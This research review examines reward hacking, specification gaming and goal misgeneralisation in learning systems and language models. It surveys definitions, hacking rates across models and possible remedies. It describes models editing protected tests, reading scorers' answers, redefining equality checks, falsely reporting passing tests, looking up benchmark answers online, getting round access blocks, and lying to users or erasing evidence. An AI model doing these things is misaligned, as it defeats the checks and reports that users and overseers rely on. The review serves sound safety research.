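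Some of the companies with the best-performing models have the lowest rates of reward hacking, but this may not mean that ability reduces hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that reward hacking is "often learned in training". If the companies with the most capable models also do the most to train hacking out of them, hacking will fall as ability rises across companies, even if greater ability makes each model better at hacking. Reinforcement learning for harder reasoning can create the opposite trend by increasing both ability and the habit of hacking.

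The tracker and the tests by Phan and colleagues, published in September 2026, share three models:

| Model | Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 differed greatly from the other two models in both tests, so the difference isn't limited to one set of tasks. But the exact rates depend on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0% on software repairs to 100% on tedious calculations. Phan and colleagues measured 47% for GPT-6 Astra, and its successor scored 0.8% on the tracker. We can't treat the drop as progress, because the model and the test both changed.

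The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the results. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's software with a general-purpose version, the average rate for Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. They tested most models with each developer's own software, so the software may account for part of the difference between companies.

A low rate of hacking can also mean that a test's problems are too easy for the model to need to hack. Gabor and colleagues suggest this may explain the decline among Anthropic's models, since a better model can solve more of a fixed set of problems honestly. Thaman's results give this explanation some support, because the two Claude 4.5 models that never hacked on the standard tasks occasionally hacked on the hard ones.

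A fairer comparison would give models of different ability the same training on hacking, and *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* comes close. It trained GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to hack on tasks where hacking did little harm, then tested them where it would do serious harm. The larger model hacked more and showed the greater relative increase. This suggests that ability increases hacking once training has made models willing to hack, although the training may have made the larger model more willing. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, and the experiment counted only successful hacks, which favours the more able model.

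## Where the comparison with reward hacking holds and where it fails

Nearly every evaluation of a released model gave it something to exploit, such as a faulty test or a planted answer file. According to claim C, a learner that works around a shortage is doing the same thing as one that games its score. Checking this requires a definition of reward hacking that doesn't already assume whether the two are the same.

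The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For any policy π, J_proxy(π) is the total proxy reward it earns on average, and J_true(π) is the same for the true reward, which measures the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

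In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. The robot's proxy reward counts only the attic.

| What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| All three rooms | 1 | 3 |

If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 and its true reward falls from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. But a robot that cleans the whole house earns the same proxy reward as one that cleans only the attic, so a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to a hack. If the proxy counted both the attic and the bedroom, it would still leave out the kitchen, but no switch would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

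The definition depends on the two rewards, the environment and the policies available to the robot. It doesn't include missing senses, scarce data or a small memory. These limits can matter only by making some policies unavailable, which can remove a harmful switch between policies but never add one. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for only one room, so it can't clean both the bedroom and the kitchen. Because the owner values each room equally, the proxy is no longer hackable.

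Skalse and colleagues also proved that if a robot can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions involve rewards that are the same for every policy. If the robot is limited to a finite list of policies, there is always some imperfect proxy that is safe. They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting either the available policies or the optimisation.

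This result covers which hacks are possible, not which ones a learner will find. A limit can still push a learner from an honest policy towards a hack. For example, models given fewer guesses at Wordle read the solution more often. The definition is also arguably too strict, as the paper acknowledges. Under it, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because an agent could do far more good, but earn less reward, by solving climate change instead.

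*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a looser definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This definition doesn't involve limits on the learner either.

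### Restricted inputs and flawed objectives

If constraint and reward hacking are separate things, we should be able to find cases with either one alone, with both and with neither.

| | Sound objective | Flawed objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs not restricted** | AlphaGo plays a surprising move that helps it win | Coding models read tests that contradict their instructions, and write code to pass them |
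| **Inputs restricted** | Blind agents learn to follow walls to their goal | A model invents a summary of an article it never received |

Constrained inputs are neither sufficient nor necessary for reward hacking. The blind agents found a method their designers hadn't planned, but it took them where the designers wanted them to go. The coding models hacked when they could see the tests, and hiding the tests nearly ended the cheating.

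The invented summary comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). The researchers gave models a set of tasks in separate files, one of which was empty. The scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the empty file, read the scoring program and made up a plausible summary. The missing article probably contributed to this hack, since a model that has the article can simply summarise it. But the made-up summary scored well only because the program did not check its content.

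Skalse and colleagues also count the evolved radio as reward hacking. It belongs in the same cell, although its lack of capacitors contributed only indirectly.

The table can't show how often constraint leads to hacking. It also has no hacks under a sound objective, because a hack is by definition a gap between the score and the purpose.

### What workarounds and hacks have in common

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a red Lego brick and stack it on another. Krakovna and colleagues report that when the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick, the arm flipped the brick upside down. This put the bottom face on top, so the arm got the reward without stacking anything.

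Krakovna and colleagues contrast the block-stacking result with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. In both cases, a learning system found an unexpected way to score highly. AlphaGo's move was welcome because its designers wanted it to win, while the height of a block's bottom face was a poor substitute for stacking. The researchers say the correctness of the specification determines whether such ingenuity is desirable.

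This is the best argument for claim C, but it shows that the two results came from the same kind of process, not that they were equally ingenious. Flipping a block is easier than stacking it, whereas Move 37 was a strong move that experts had overlooked.

Many workarounds, shortcuts and hacks are also alike in that they are the easiest route available. Thaman describes a task in which a model had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log. The honest method takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by listing the files, finding an index that contained the answers, and copying them. When Thaman removed the index, o3 used the honest method.

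The shortcut a neural network takes in training is often whatever it can learn fastest. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to open chests in a maze where keys were scarce. In a new maze with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned a reward for opening a chest.

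Designers tend to miss these routes because they have one method in mind. Krakovna and colleagues describe another case, in which people judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The designers had assumed that if the hand looked as if it was holding the object, it was.

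### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A learner can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the goal exactly. But during training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

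When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. To check what it was aiming for, they made the end wall passable. In all 114 trials where it reached the wall, the agent ran straight through, so it seems to have learned to move right rather than to reach the wall or the coin.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It is hard to detect from the success rate alone, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests the small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

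Goal misgeneralisation is a shortcut that an agent learns, rather than a classifier, and as with other shortcuts, the failure shows up in the score. The CoinRun agent earns nothing when it runs past the coin, whereas the reward-hacking robot arm keeps earning points for flipping the block.

The CoinRun agent could see the coin, and agents in the later experiment trained on 100,000 levels. But the training lacked levels in which the coin and the right-hand end were in different places. We could call that an input constraint, though adding any number of similar levels wouldn't have removed it.

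Capacity doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example sums, each with two unknown numbers. In each example, the computer asked for the unknown values before answering. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It had apparently learned always to ask a question first.

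Researchers don't always distinguish shortcuts from hacks. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) says that models trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays "reward hacked" by recognising which hospital a scan came from. This cue was useful because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, but the models did much worse on unfamiliar scans. "Shortcut" is the better word here because the failure showed up in the models' accuracy.

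*BAITBENCH* has cases that are both shortcuts and hacks. It asked coding agents to build models that predict a number for each row of a dataset. In one task, several rows came from the same source, such as the same user, and each source had its own hidden offset. An agent could score well on the public test by looking up each source's average. This was a shortcut because it failed on new sources, and a hack because it raised the score the agent was optimising without producing a model that worked on new data.

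### Models that recognise a hack as unwanted

An image classifier that relies on the background receives only images and labels, so it has no information that its designers would object. Current language models can often describe what their users want, and they sometimes write that a hack is unwanted.

In one of METR's tests, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and disabled a step needed to measure the time properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user intended.

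A model that answers "no" afterwards may not have recognised the problem before it acted. Reasoning written before the action is better evidence. AISI found cases where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The agents in *BAITBENCH* also often acknowledged the shortcut, but this didn't necessarily mean they thought it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed some awareness in every run that both judges classed as a hack, but explicitly questioned the method's validity in only 34.7% of its hacking runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1% of its hacking runs and usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy.

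In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) changed how often a model cheated without changing what it recognised about the task. They had Qwen3.6-27B write stories, none of which mentioned hacking, about everyday tasks going well or badly. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story as a measure of "task badness". On impossible coding tasks, this measure rose over the turns before the model edited a test it was told not to change.

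They then altered the activity directly. On one impossible task, the model normally cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness lowered this to 39%. The model still recognised every time that no honest solution could pass, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but for a worse reason: in 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

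In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that ended in a hack, so recognising that a task is impossible doesn't determine whether a model cheats on it. The pattern differed between models, though, and recognising that a task is impossible isn't quite the same as recognising that cheating is unwanted.

Attempts to hide a hack would be stronger evidence, since there is little reason to hide something users would accept. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. The behaviour it classes as deceptive includes lying to users and erasing evidence. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

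This difference is partly between kinds of learner rather than between shortcuts and hacks. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. METR notes that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that it was hacking. In this respect, it was like the image classifier.

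### Ingenuity or a failure to grasp intent?

People who see hacking as ingenuity can point to the skill some hacks require. In another METR test, o3 redefined "equal" in the software so that any comparison of its answer with the right one came out true. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking, then looked online for the answers and decoded them. This was a hard problem, though not one anyone wanted solved, and Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures.

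Krakovna and colleagues add that researchers who only want to know how well an algorithm pursues a given objective should welcome such results, because the algorithm did exactly what they specified.

The opposing view is that a hack shows a system has failed to understand the purpose of its task. The boat is the clearest example, and Rogero says that simple learning algorithms found their early hacks "more or less by accident". Even capable models may misunderstand what a task allows, which AISI suggests as one possible reason they often describe their cheating as acceptable. Some hacks also look more like habit than insight. On one METR task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist.

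Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a prediction that bears on this disagreement. If models hack on impulse, more reasoning should reduce hacking, but if they hack deliberately, it should increase it. All six models they compared hacked more with high reasoning effort than with low. This is only weak evidence for deliberate hacking, because the error bars overlapped for three of the models and the two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort.

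The two views conflict less than they seem to, because finding an ingenious way to reach a goal is a different ability from understanding which goal was intended. The agent steering the boat showed little of either. o3 wrote an ingenious program that found the scorer's answer, and it could say that the user didn't want this. For claim B, this means a hack can be evidence of ability, but only to the extent that it was hard to find and carry out.

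### Why the remedies differ

The remedy for a shortcut like the one in CoinRun is more varied data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues got a similar result in a game where agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had periods without monsters and learned to go back to the apples.

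A little variety in the training data isn't always enough to prevent a shortcut. In one of Langosco's mazes, the agent was trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within an area around that corner, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large. More capacity can also help, but only if the learner was too small to learn the true rule.

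Neither remedy would fix the Lego task. Flipping the block earns the reward wherever the block starts, so more varied starting positions would only teach the arm to flip it from anywhere. Extra capacity may make a hack easier, as it did for the larger networks that kept a car from joining the motorway. The arm needs a better objective, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A better objective would not help the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already correct.

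Designers can also give a system less access to the measure. METR found that o3 hacked over 43 times as often on one set of tasks as on another, perhaps because the entire scoring function was visible in the first set. Those tasks may also have been harder. Thaman tested several protections separately and found that hardening the scoring system cut hacking by 41.5% and restricting file access cut it by 36.9%.

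Language models, unlike classifiers, can be asked not to hack, but this works unevenly. In *BAITBENCH*, a rule against invalid methods reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points on average. It cut GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. When Rogero reproduced a METR task, o3 hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat and 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs for each prompt, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the instructions clearly didn't solve the problem.

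METR warns that if a monitor catches only obvious hacks, penalising them during training may teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function and then fixing them.

Data and objectives can both matter when a hack exploits the data. In *BAITBENCH*, hacking fell from 70.7% of judgements on datasets with 100 rows to 47.9% on those with 100,000. It didn't fall in the task with a hidden offset for each source, where looking up the average remained the easiest way to score well.

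Blocking access can also lead to new workarounds. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, agents that had been using GitHub to cheat tried other commands to get round the block. This is the closest reward hacking comes to claim A, because a limit came first and a new method followed. But the block restricted the agents' actions rather than their inputs, and they were already trying to cheat before it.
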